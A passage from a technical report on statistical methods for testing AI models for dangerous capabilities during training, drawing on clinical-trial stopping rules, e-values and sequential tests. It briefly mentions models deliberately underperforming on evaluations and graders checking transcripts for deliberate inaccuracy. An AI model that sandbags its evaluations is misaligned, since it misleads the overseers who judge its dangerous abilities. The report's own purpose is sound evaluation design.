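Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards that make the model refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several scores on biological and chemical weapons tests from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because refusals tended to lower the scores. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Expert testers also found that it made over-optimistic plans and guessed at figures, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only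 version. To check whether removing refusals has damaged a model, testers can compare it with the ordinary version on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

They should also read some of the transcripts before trusting the score. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that model's system card on one such check. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from tests of four snapshots (two partly trained, the final one and a helpful-only one) and had another model grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. If each snapshot supplied 250 transcripts and a grader that missed nothing found no problems in one snapshot's transcripts, that snapshot's true problem rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

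### Which snapshot a score describes

Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. xAI also tested Grok 4.20 throughout training. But both companies mostly publish results for the final version, so outsiders can rarely check the trend or see how early a warning appeared.

An assessment can also combine scores from different snapshots. Participants in Anthropic's expert exercises generally used the earlier helpful-only snapshot, which the company describes as representative of the final model. Using an earlier snapshot is reasonable if the model changed little in between, but in the middle of a run the resulting score can be badly wrong. If the developer in the example run used the score of a helpful-only copy prepared on day 25 for its day 50 report, it would report a success rate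 of 1% for a model that succeeds 8% of the time. An interim report should therefore give the training step and preparation behind every score.

### Cheap screens and expert studies

Two-stage testing saves the most when the second stage relies on experts. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates worked with language model experts for 16 hours, and independent specialists graded their plans. Anthropic says it may omit its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

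The developer has to decide what score on the quick automated test triggers an expert study. In the example run, a trigger of two successes in 300 attempts is much safer than a trigger of six, which corresponds to the 2% alert threshold. A checkpoint with a true rate of exactly 2% would get fewer than six successes 44% of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of six or more successes in 300 | Chance of two or more |
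|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost none | 4% |
| 1% | 8% | 80% |
| 2% | 56% | 98% |
| 8% | almost certain | almost certain |

With the lower trigger, the developer would probably send the day-25 checkpoint to experts, which is earlier than necessary. It would rarely send the day-12.5 checkpoint, so the extra protection requires about one additional study in this run.

A screen stops being useful once every new model passes it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to give significant help with known biological and chemical weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards, so another pass changes little. A developer needs a harder screen to detect the next level of ability.

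Expert studies cover parts of an attack that automated tests leave out, but they are not necessarily more precise. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on which experts the developer recruits.

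### How precise a score is

For n independent attempts with success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is largest when p is 50%. The difference between two scores has a standard error about 1.4 times that of one score.

| Questions or attempts | 95% margin for a score near 50% | 95% margin for the difference between two such scores | Highest rate compatible with no successes (95%) |
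|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16 points | ±23 points | 8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±8 points | 1% |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points | 0.3% |

Verma describes a 36-question comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500 questions. With 36 questions, two models can differ by 20 points by chance alone. This margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

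In the example run, testers would expect 24 successes in 300 attempts on day 50, a success rate of 8% with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. They could be confident that the model had passed the 2% alert threshold, but not that it was still below the 10% capability threshold. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 2,800 attempts.

These figures assume that every attempt is independent, which is rarely true when testers repeat the same questions. If n attempts include m tries at each question, and the outcomes for a question have correlation ρ, the test is equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent attempts. For example, ten tries at each of 30 questions, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 55 independent attempts rather than 300. The margin for a score near 50% would then be 13 points instead of six. New questions are usually more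 informative than repeats, although repeats are necessary to detect a model that succeeds only occasionally.

Changing a test can affect scores as much as chance does. Anthropic updated the software for one of its virology tests and ran two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, but a developer tracking a trend could easily mistake such a shift for progress. A developer that changes a test during a training run should therefore retest its earlier checkpoints.

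### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

Running a fixed number of attempts is wasteful when the answer is obvious early. But testers who stop at the first high count of successes will raise too many false alarms, just as investigators do when they check trial data too often. (Testing a series of checkpoints creates the same problem on a larger scale.) Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945 and first used in quality control, lets testers check after every attempt without exceeding a chosen error rate.

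The tester compares two hypotheses by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each attempt, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome under the dangerous hypothesis, divided by its probability under the safe one. Suppose the safe hypothesis is that the model succeeds at most 1% of the time, and the dangerous hypothesis is that it succeeds 5% of the time. Each success multiplies the score by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

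Three successes multiply the score by 125, and 44 failures then reduce it to about 20.4. A 45th failure would bring it below 20, so three successes set off the alarm only if they come within 47 attempts. Two successes must come within seven attempts, and four within 87. A model with a true success rate of 5% would set off the alarm after roughly 90 attempts on average. At 8%, the rate on day 50, the average is about 40 attempts instead of the planned 300.

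The threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the next attempt multiplies the score by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.95/0.99 with probability 0.99. The average multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, as in a fair bet, and it is lower if the true rate is below 1%. Now imagine many testers who each start with a score of 1 and stop on reaching 20. If more than one in 20 got there, their average score would be above 1, which is impossible with fair or unfavourable bets. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939:

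P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the score must reach 20. In this example, the actual chance of a false alarm is only about 3%, because the last success usually takes the score well past 20.

A score with this property is an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the safe hypothesis is true. If a running e-value keeps this property whenever the tester stops, it gives an anytime-valid test. The limit on false alarms then holds even if testers stop early because they run out of money, or add another 200 attempts because the result looks interesting.

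This flexibility can make a test less likely to detect a real effect. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a clinical trial with 20 planned looks at the data. An e-value test detected a real treatment effect 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a conventional design that fixed its schedule in advance. When the data were monitored continuously, the e-value test detected the effect more often than the conventional design. Testing a checkpoint is closer to continuous monitoring, since software can easily update the score after every attempt.

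Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that an e-value test can be weak if its designer expects an effect much larger or smaller than the real one. The example has this weakness. One success offsets about 39 failures, so the score tends to rise only if the true success rate is above 2.5%. A model at the 2% alert threshold would set off the alarm in only about 40% of tests, however many attempts it had.

Testers could use 2% as the dangerous hypothesis instead, but a model that succeeds 2% of the time would need around 800 attempts on average to set off the alarm. They could also average the scores from the 2% and 5% versions, since an average of e-values is an e-value. The combined test could eventually detect either rate, but three successes would have to come within 34 attempts instead of 47 to set off the alarm.

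### Tools for stopping early

Researchers published several tools based on these ideas in 2026. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from clinical trials that examines results in batches and uses a stricter standard of evidence to allow for the repeated checks. Testers can stop when a score is precise enough, when it is clearly above or below a threshold, or when more data would add little. Across 206 models that process images and text, stopping at a margin of 2.5 points reduced the amount of testing by 80%, while a margin of 1.5 points still required about half of the full test.

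Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of strong models. Their method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Part of the advantage came from using more questions on difficult pairs, up to all 14,400. They recommend the method for sorting the many checkpoints that developers produce during training. In one experiment, it discarded models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points and used 30% of the full budget.

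The UK institute's stopping tool, optstop, estimates performance on each question and on the test as a whole. By default, it stops when it estimates a 97% chance that the score lies within a range narrower than five points. It can also stop when the range is no longer shrinking. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. He ran every planned attempt while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. The score at that point differed from the full score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Stopping early would have avoided 93% to 97% of the planned attempts when answers received a continuous score, and 59% to 84% with pass/fail scoring.

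The tool works with Inspect, the institute's testing software. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, Inspect logs every attempt that a stopping rule skips. An auditor can therefore see where testers saved effort, which matters if they had a reason to prefer a low score.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets testers choose each question based on earlier answers. They look for a failure mode, which is a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of all possible inputs and on which an AI system scores below a target. Testers of dangerous abilities would instead look for a kind of task on which the model succeeds too often. Choosing questions this way makes the average score meaningless, but an e-value can still show that the testers have found such a group.

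In simulations with science questions, testers who already knew where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 questions. Testers who had to find it needed more, but those who adapted their choices did much better than those with a fixed plan, who often passed systems that had a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that a pass is correct for that particular audit, but people could mistake it for proof that the system has no weakness.

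### Stopping too early on rare successes

AISI acknowledges that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because one success can be the whole point of the test.

Suppose testers using Wald's test also stop and clear the model when the running score falls to 1/20, which takes 73 failures in a row. That is good evidence against a 5% success rate, since a model at that rate would fail 73 times in a row only about 2% of the time. But a model at the 2% alert threshold would do so 23% of the time. The test is valid for the 5% rate the testers chose, but a manager who hears only that the model passed may think the result shows more than that.

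Arviv and colleagues' method has a different problem with rare successes, because it assumes that average scores follow a bell curve. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that its first 100 attempts will all fail. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, so a rule that stops at a target precision would end the test immediately. This is not a concern for the ordinary benchmark scores used in their experiments. The method also discards low scorers early, which makes sense for a developer who wants the best model, but a safety tester has to take more care over checkpoints that appear weak.

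The optstop tool deals with part of this problem through a correction that makes it sample for longer when scores are very low. Pilditch tested the correction on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Stronger corrections used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 planned attempts and added little accuracy.

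In that experiment, however, Pilditch set the correction to apply whenever estimated performance was below 10%, instead of the default 1%. If the tool relied on its early estimate of 2.7%, the default setting would not trigger the correction, and the test could still stop after 120 attempts. The tool's model of the whole test also can't represent a success rate below 0.25% on any question, so it could not distinguish the example run's first checkpoint, at 0.01%, from its second, at 0.1%. In a separate simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. These problems matter little when estimating an ordinary benchmark score, but a developer should adjust the settings before using the tool to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

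A theorem by Zhou and colleagues supports a more cautious rule for clearing models. In their setup, testers set a budget, the number of questions by which they expect to have found any weakness. Until testers have used the whole budget, an anytime-valid test's chance of correctly passing a sound system cannot exceed its permitted rate of wrong passes, so a test with a 5% error rate can pass a sound system early at most 5% of the time. This is because testers who change their approach as they learn might find a weakness with their next question. The theorem does not apply to a fixed task with a fixed success rate, where a run of failures can rule out a specified rate early. But testers who are still improving their prompts and tools are in much the same position as the testers in the theorem.

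A developer can therefore stop early to raise an alarm, but should make all the planned attempts before clearing a checkpoint. It should also continue sampling after an alarm if it needs to know how far the model is above the threshold. The attempts saved by stopping early can go to tasks where the model has never succeeded. Suppose a developer plans 2,000 attempts at each of five tasks, and stopping early on four of them saves 60% of their attempts. It can use the 4,800 saved attempts on the fifth task. If the model fails all 6,800 attempts at that task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.04%, compared with 0.15% after 2,000 failures.

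## Controlling error over repeated tests

If a developer accepts a 5% risk of a false positive at each evaluation, the risk of at least one over the whole training run is higher, because any evaluation can produce a high score by chance. Investigators who check a clinical trial several times have the same problem, so they require stronger evidence at each check. AI developers can use only some of these corrections. The corrections mainly prevent false positives about a treatment that stays the same, whereas a developer tests a model that keeps changing and faces greater danger from false negatives.

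### How errors add up

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows how often investigators would find a difference between two equally effective treatments if they repeatedly tested the accumulating data at the 5% level. The last column below gives the corresponding rate for K tests on separate samples, 1 − 0.95^K.

| Number of tests | At least one false positive, accumulating data | At least one false positive, separate samples |
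|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

The error grows more slowly in a trial because successive looks share most of their data. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the correlation between two looks as the square root of the ratio of the amount of data at the earlier look to the amount at the later one. With five equally spaced looks, the fourth and fifth have a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89, so the fifth look adds less chance of error than an independent test would.

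Checkpoints are more like separate samples, since testers make 300 new attempts on a new version of the model each time. If they reuse the same questions, a model that does unusually well on a particular wording at one checkpoint may do so again at the next, so the true figure will fall between the two columns.

However, the error reaches 22.6% only if the model is exactly at the threshold at all five looks. Suppose the developer in the example run raises an alarm at 11 or more successes in 300 attempts, a result that a model at the 2% alert threshold would achieve 4.1% of the time. If the model stayed at 2%, the chance of an alarm would be 19% over five looks and 42% over the thirteen looks of a schedule that tests at every 25% increase in compute. But the true rate in the example run is only 1% on day 25 and lower before that, so the chance of a false alarm before the model passes 2% is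 about 0.03%. (These figures, like the later ones for the example run, are original calculations from invented success rates, not published results.) Repeated testing therefore inflates the error seriously when an ability stalls just below a threshold, but only slightly when the ability grows quickly past it.

### Boundaries for five looks

Pocock surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was under way. Of the 38 who described their policy on stopping early, 22 had no rule at all. Pocock proposed a simple rule that applies the same stricter standard at every look. With five looks, each test must be significant at the 1.58% level to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

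Statisticians usually express this standard as a boundary for z, the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96 in either direction. With five looks, Pocock's boundary is 2.41 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, so it starts much higher and falls as data accumulate. Each constant gives a 5% chance of crossing the boundary at least once in the five looks when the treatments are equally effective, after allowing for the correlation between looks.

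| Look | Share of data | Pocock boundary | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Error spent so far, Pocock type | Error spent so far, O'Brien-Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5% | 5% |

The choice of boundary can decide whether a trial's result counts as significant. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock describes, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to another by the fifth look. The z was about 2.06, which would be significant in a single test but was well short of Pocock's boundary of 2.41, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. The same z would have just passed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.04.

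That low final boundary helped make the O'Brien-Fleming method popular because investigators can add interim looks without needing many more patients. DeMets and Lan also point out that early patients may not be typical of later ones and that early results depend on few events, so it makes sense to stop early only for an extreme result. They describe a trial of the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart attack survivors. At the sixth of seven planned looks, z was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after long discussion the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early.

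The board had met on calendar dates, so the looks did not fall at equal steps in the number of deaths, as the original method assumed. This led Lan and DeMets to develop spending functions. Investigators choose a function α(t) in advance, where t is the share of the planned data collected so far and α(t) is the total false-positive error they may have used by then. For an overall error of 5%, the functions that approximate the two boundaries are:

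O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas. If a board that has looked at 40% of the data wants an unplanned look at 50%, the O'Brien-Fleming function allows a total of 0.56% by that point. The board has already used 0.19%, so it sets the boundary for the new look to use the remaining 0.36%, approximately. A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat used a similar function, and its board stopped it for unexpected harm after less than 10% of the expected events had occurred.

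Investigators could abuse this freedom by looking again as soon as a result is near the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual functions, more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error, but that someone who tried hard enough could double the error with a badly chosen function. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) advises against using a result near the boundary as a reason to move the next look forward.

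This is awkward for AI developers, who have good reason to test again soon after a high score. But the warning applies to looks that reuse earlier data. A developer that makes fresh attempts each time can set a total error budget and decide before each look how much of it to use. Chance in the old attempts cannot affect the new ones, whatever prompted the look, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most the total budget. For example, the developer could allow 0.5% for each of five scheduled looks and reserve 2.5% for up to five more. It would then need 14 successes in 300 attempts, instead of 11, to raise an alarm at the 2% threshold.

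A developer that uses Bayesian methods and wants to limit false alarms still needs to correct for repeated tests. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials that stopped once the estimated probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5%. With 20 checks of the data, an ineffective treatment passed about 13.5% of the time. To reduce this to 2.5%, they had to require a probability of about 99.8%. Some Bayesian statisticians reply that the final probability already expresses what the data show, however often anyone checked. This is reasonable if the starting assumptions are right, but in AI testing, the company that wants to continue training would often choose them.

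### Reversing the burden of proof

All these methods start by assuming no effect and require strong evidence to reject that assumption. A developer that copies them assumes its model is below the threshold and continues training until the data show otherwise. A test with too few attempts or a poor prompt then makes the developer more likely to continue.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries make this worse because they are strictest at the start. Applied to the alert threshold with 300 attempts per look, they would require about 18 successes at the first look, then 14, 13, 12 and 11. If a model unexpectedly reached a 5% success rate by day 6, testers would miss it 75% of the time with the 18-success rule, compared with 11% if they used the final look's 11-success rule from the beginning. Investigators in a clinical trial accept strict early boundaries because a premature claim of benefit can mislead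 doctors for years, but a developer needs early warning of a dangerous ability.

Even trials may benefit from spending more of the error budget early. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) searched for the boundaries that would end a trial of an effective treatment with the fewest participants on average. The best designs usually spent much of the error early. They needed 25% to 35% fewer participants than O'Brien-Fleming designs, and 5% to 10% fewer than Pocock or Lan-DeMets designs. A developer that cares about early warning should therefore prefer a constant or front-loaded rule. But front-loading only changes when false alarms are permitted, and does not limit missed crossings.

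To limit missed crossings directly, the developer can reverse the hypothesis by assuming that the ability is at or above the threshold and continuing training only if the results are strong evidence that it is below. The table compares this with the ordinary rule at the 10% capability threshold, using 300 attempts and an error of at most 5%. The ordinary rule stops training at 40 or more successes, while the reversed rule allows it to continue only with 21 or fewer.

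| True success rate | Chance that training continues, ordinary rule | Chance that training continues, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost certain | 95% |
| 8% | almost certain | 30% |
| 10% | 96% | 5% |
| 12% | 74% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 19% | almost none |

On day 50 of the example run, the true rate is 8% and training is three days from crossing the capability threshold. The ordinary rule would almost certainly let training continue, while the reversed rule would stop it 70% of the time. Those stops would technically be false alarms, but few people would regret stopping so close to the threshold.

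Clinical trials already use versions of this idea. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a "reciprocal" futility test, which assumes that the treatment has a worthwhile benefit and looks for evidence against it. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* distinguishes alpha-spending functions, which set boundaries for declaring success, from beta-spending functions, which set boundaries for giving up. Giving up on a treatment that works is the closest equivalent to clearing a dangerous model, and repeated looks make that error more likely too. In simulations of pass/fail outcomes, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that checking for futility without correcting for repeated looks reduced the chance of detecting a real difference to well below the planned 80%.

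Reversing the rule, so that a model is presumed to be above the alert threshold until tests show otherwise, gives the developer an incentive to test thoroughly. By the rule of three, clearing a model at the 2% threshold takes about 150 attempts even if it fails them all. With 300 attempts, testers can clear the model only if it succeeds at most once.

Under some conditions, the reversed rule also needs no correction for the number of looks. (This argument is original, not taken from the trial literature.) Suppose the ability only grows and the developer stops at the first checkpoint it cannot clear. To clear any dangerous checkpoint, the developer must first wrongly clear the earliest one above the threshold. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the chance of any wrong clearance during the run is also at most 5%, however many looks there are. The argument fails if the ability can fall and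 rise again, or if testers may repeat a failed test until the model passes. With five attempts, a model exactly on the threshold could pass up to 22.6% of the time.

The main drawback is that safe models often fail the test. On day 25, the true success rate is 1%, half the alert threshold, but testers would see two or more successes in 300 attempts 80% of the time and could not clear the model. With about 1,000 attempts instead, they could clear it about 80% of the time. To save effort, the developer could plan one follow-up in advance. If two or more of the 300 attempts succeed, testers make 1,000 new attempts and clear the model if no more than 11 succeed. A model with a true success rate of exactly 2% would pass at either stage less than 4% of the time.

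A developer can pass even this test by testing badly. In the framework that Zhou and colleagues use, a system passes an audit when the evidence counts against the assumption that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find a serious weakness. A pass therefore supports a broad claim of safety only if that strategy would have found any existing weakness. For a capability test, a pass means only that the success rate is below the threshold with the testers' own prompts and tools.

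### A different model at every look

Investigators can pool all the results of a trial because the treatment stays the same. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of international guidance, tells sponsors to discuss unexpected differences between stages of a trial, since these may affect how regulators interpret its results. In a training run, however, testers are looking for differences between stages.

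A developer that pooled its results as a trial does could miss the danger. In the example run, the expected numbers of successes at the five looks are about 0.03, 0.3, 3, 24 and 120. By day 50, the pooled rate is 27 successes in 1,200 attempts, or about 2.3%, although the current model succeeds 8% of the time. By day 100, the pooled rate is 9.8%, so a developer relying on it would conclude that the finished model was just below the 10% capability threshold, when the model succeeds on 40% of attempts.

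A running score such as Wald's has the same problem if testers carry it from one checkpoint to the next, because low success rates at earlier checkpoints can offset a later rise. In the version that compares success rates of 1% and 5%, three successes in the first 900 attempts would reduce the score from 1 to about 10^−14. If the model then succeeded in 24 of 300 attempts on day 50, the score would rise only to about 0.007, far below the 20 needed for an alarm.

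Change detection avoids this by discarding earlier reassuring results. In the simplest version, testers reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long series of failures can't keep later scores low. On day 50, the score would start near 1, so it would reach 20 about as quickly as in a test of that checkpoint alone. Zhou and colleagues include change detection in some versions of their audit test.

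Repeatedly restarting the score weakens the guarantee, because the score will eventually reach any alarm level by chance. Testers can therefore no longer limit the overall probability of a false alarm over an unlimited period. They can instead control the average number of attempts before a false alarm, which is at least as large as the alarm level. An alarm level of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 attempts or more. For a model that succeeds no more than 1% of the time, raising the level to 30,000 would guarantee an average of at least 30,000 attempts, or 20 complete runs of five looks. An 8% success rate would still trigger the alarm after roughly 120 attempts.

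A developer that tests a model only five times hardly needs change detection, since it knows the model has changed between tests and can restart the score each time. The method is more useful when testers run small batches frequently, because weak evidence of a recent rise in capability can build up over several batches.

Testers could also fit a trend through the results from all the checkpoints, for instance by assuming that the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), increase by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Every test would then provide some information about the current checkpoint, even if the model had changed since that test.

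In the example run, adding the first three looks to the day-50 result narrows the margin of error by less than 1%, because they produce so few successes. On day 25, the success counts are zero, zero and three, and the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep, so it can't produce a sensible forecast. If the model were tested after every 25% increase in compute, the results just before the current checkpoint would be more informative. For a checkpoint with a success rate near 8%, the trend would then narrow the margin by about 14%, as much as making about 400 attempts instead of 300.

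That improvement depends on the fitted curve having the right shape. If an ability rises slowly over several tests and then jumps, the fitted trend will probably fall below the latest result, and testers may dismiss that result as noise. A developer can use the trend to raise an alarm earlier, but shouldn't use it to clear a checkpoint whose own score is too high.

### Faults that repeat at every look

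Repeated tests protect less against missing a dangerous ability when the misses share a cause. If each test has a 20% chance of missing the ability and the misses are independent, the chance that three tests all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if every miss comes from the same fault, such as a prompt that fails to bring out the ability, the chance stays at 20% however many tests are run.

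Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose the testing programme has a fault with probability f that hides the ability at every look, and that without this fault each look misses the ability independently with probability m. The chance of missing the ability at all K looks is then f + (1 − f)m^K. The table shows this chance when the total probability of a miss at any one look is fixed at 20% but the amount due to the shared fault varies.

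| Chance of a shared fault | Missed at one look | Missed at three looks | Missed at ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even if the shared fault accounts for only a quarter of the risk, testers are almost seven times as likely to miss the ability in all three tests as they would be if the errors were independent. After the first few tests, more tests of the same ability barely reduce the risk of missing it.

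This kind of dependence has the opposite effect on false alarms. The Šidák correction, which tests each of K hypotheses at the level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), gives an overall error of exactly α when the tests are independent. *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses* explains that the correction is stricter than necessary when the test results tend to rise and fall together. A statistician used to trials may therefore regard dependence between looks as harmless or even helpful, which is correct for false alarms, but assuming the same for missed crossings is a dangerous mistake.

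Repeated tests are likely to share faults because developers usually keep the test set-up the same to compare scores over time. The token limit that made Verma's mathematics model appear broken would have produced the same error at every checkpoint. A model that has learned to recognise the test and deliberately underperform may also do so each time.

To reduce this risk, a developer has to vary the method as well as the date. It can keep one fixed test to track the trend and let a second team choose its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If each team has a 20% chance of missing the ability and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it in the same round of testing is 4%. One extra team would then reduce the risk more than any number of repeats with a faulty set-up. The testers can also try the whole procedure on an older model known to have the ability. A score of zero would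 reveal a fault in the set-up, though a good score would not prove that the procedure works equally well on a new checkpoint.

### Testing many abilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one danger. Testing ten abilities at five points during training makes 50 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 92%. The Šidák correction would reduce the permitted chance of a false alarm on each test to about 0.1%.

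That would make the tests much less sensitive. At the 2% alert threshold, testers would need 16 successes in 300 attempts to raise an alarm, instead of 11. They would then miss a model with a 5% success rate 57% of the time at any one look, compared with 11% without the correction. Each ability added to the list would also make the existing tests less sensitive. This would penalise the developer for testing more widely, which is hard to defend when the purpose is to find dangers.

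With the reversed rule, the developer has to clear the model on every ability, and it can test each one at the ordinary 5% level. If the model is above the threshold on even one ability, the chance of clearing it on all ten is at most 5%, because it would have to pass the test for that ability. But a safe model has more chances to fail. If its true success rate is 0.1% on each of ten unrelated tasks, there is a 31% chance that it will succeed at least twice in 300 attempts on one or more of them. The planned follow-up of 1,000 new attempts would clear nearly all of these false alarms. Testing more abilities this way requires extra attempts, whereas the Šidák correction leads to more missed crossings.

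### Scores that have just crossed a line

When investigators stop a trial because of an impressive result, that result usually overstates the benefit. The draft E20 guidance explains that trials are more likely to stop when the data are extreme. The earlier FDA guidance adds that the bias also affects outcomes correlated with the main one.

Researchers disagree about how much early stopping inflates estimated effects in practice. In a 2010 review, Bassler and colleagues compared trials stopped early for benefit with completed trials of the same questions, and found larger effects in the stopped trials. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. If the trials with the highest results stop early, the ones that continue will tend to have results that are too low, so part of the difference comes from separating the two groups.

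The same thing happens with repeated tests of a model. If many checkpoints all have a true success rate of 3%, and testers raise an alarm at 11 successes in 300 attempts, about 29% of the checkpoints would trigger the alarm, with an average measured rate of 4.2%. The others would average 2.5%, and the whole group would average 3%. Bassler and colleagues' concern applies to anyone who reads only the results that triggered the alarm, and the critics point out that the remaining results are biased too.

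An overestimate after an alarm may lead the developer to take stronger precautions than it needs. An underestimate after a checkpoint passes is more dangerous. If testers clear a checkpoint only when they see at most one success in 300 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 1% will pass about 20% of the time, and its measured rate when it passes will average 0.25%. If a developer combined that figure for day 25 with an accurate rate of 0.1% for day 12.5, the double-logarithmic forecasting method would predict a success rate of about 1.1% on day 100, when the true rate is 40%.

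The E20 draft recommends that when a trial stops early, sponsors report both the analysis that led to the decision and one that includes all the data that arrived afterwards. A developer can go further, because new attempts on a saved checkpoint are easier to obtain than new patients. Once testers have decided whether to raise an alarm or clear the checkpoint, they can run a fresh batch of a fixed size and estimate the success rate from that batch alone. Since the batch played no part in the decision, the decision can't bias the estimate.

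## Rules for stopping, slowing or continuing training

A test result protects people only if somebody acts on it. Clinical trials offer two models for deciding how to respond to a worrying score: the rules for ending a trial early, and the rules cancer researchers use to decide whether to give the next patients a higher dose. AI developers have also written rules for training, but most of their pauses in 2026 followed events that those rules did not cover.

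### Benefit, harm and futility

Investigators usually demand more evidence to stop a clinical trial for benefit than for harm, and they often set a stricter boundary for benefit. Evidence of benefit has to convince doctors outside the trial, whereas investigators can stop for harm once they are sure enough that they should not give the drug to the next patient.

Investigators usually judge whether a trial is futile by calculating conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far. Suppose a trial is half finished and z, the standardised difference between the treatments, is only 0.5. If the trend continues, the chance that the final z exceeds 1.96 is about 4%. If the drug instead works as well as the investigators assumed when they designed the trial to have a 90% chance of success, the chance is about 51%. They have to choose the assumption in advance,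 because after a poor start they could pick whichever one supports what they already want to do.

A training run has no counterpart to stopping for benefit, since a reassuring result is a reason to continue. The harm rule carries over easily, and a developer stops when it can no longer be confident that the next stretch of training is safe. The futility rule becomes a question of whether safeguards will be ready in time. If a model will probably cross the capability threshold in 23 days but stronger security will take 30 days to build, training at full speed is likely to end in a pause, and the developer can know this weeks ahead.

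Boundaries can be binding or advisory. Suppose investigators promise to stop a drug trial for futility halfway through if z is below 1. This rule ends some trials of ineffective drugs that would otherwise have crossed the final boundary by chance, so statisticians can lower that boundary from 1.96 to about 1.85 and still limit false claims of benefit to 2.5%. If the investigators continue anyway, that rate rises to about 3.2%. Many statisticians avoid this problem by setting the final boundary as if there were no futility rule, which leaves the monitoring committee free to treat the rule as advice.

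A rule that presumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise limits wrong clearances over a whole training run only if the developer stops at the first failure. A developer that treats a failure as advice and keeps training until the next evaluation loses this guarantee.

### A misleading warning sign

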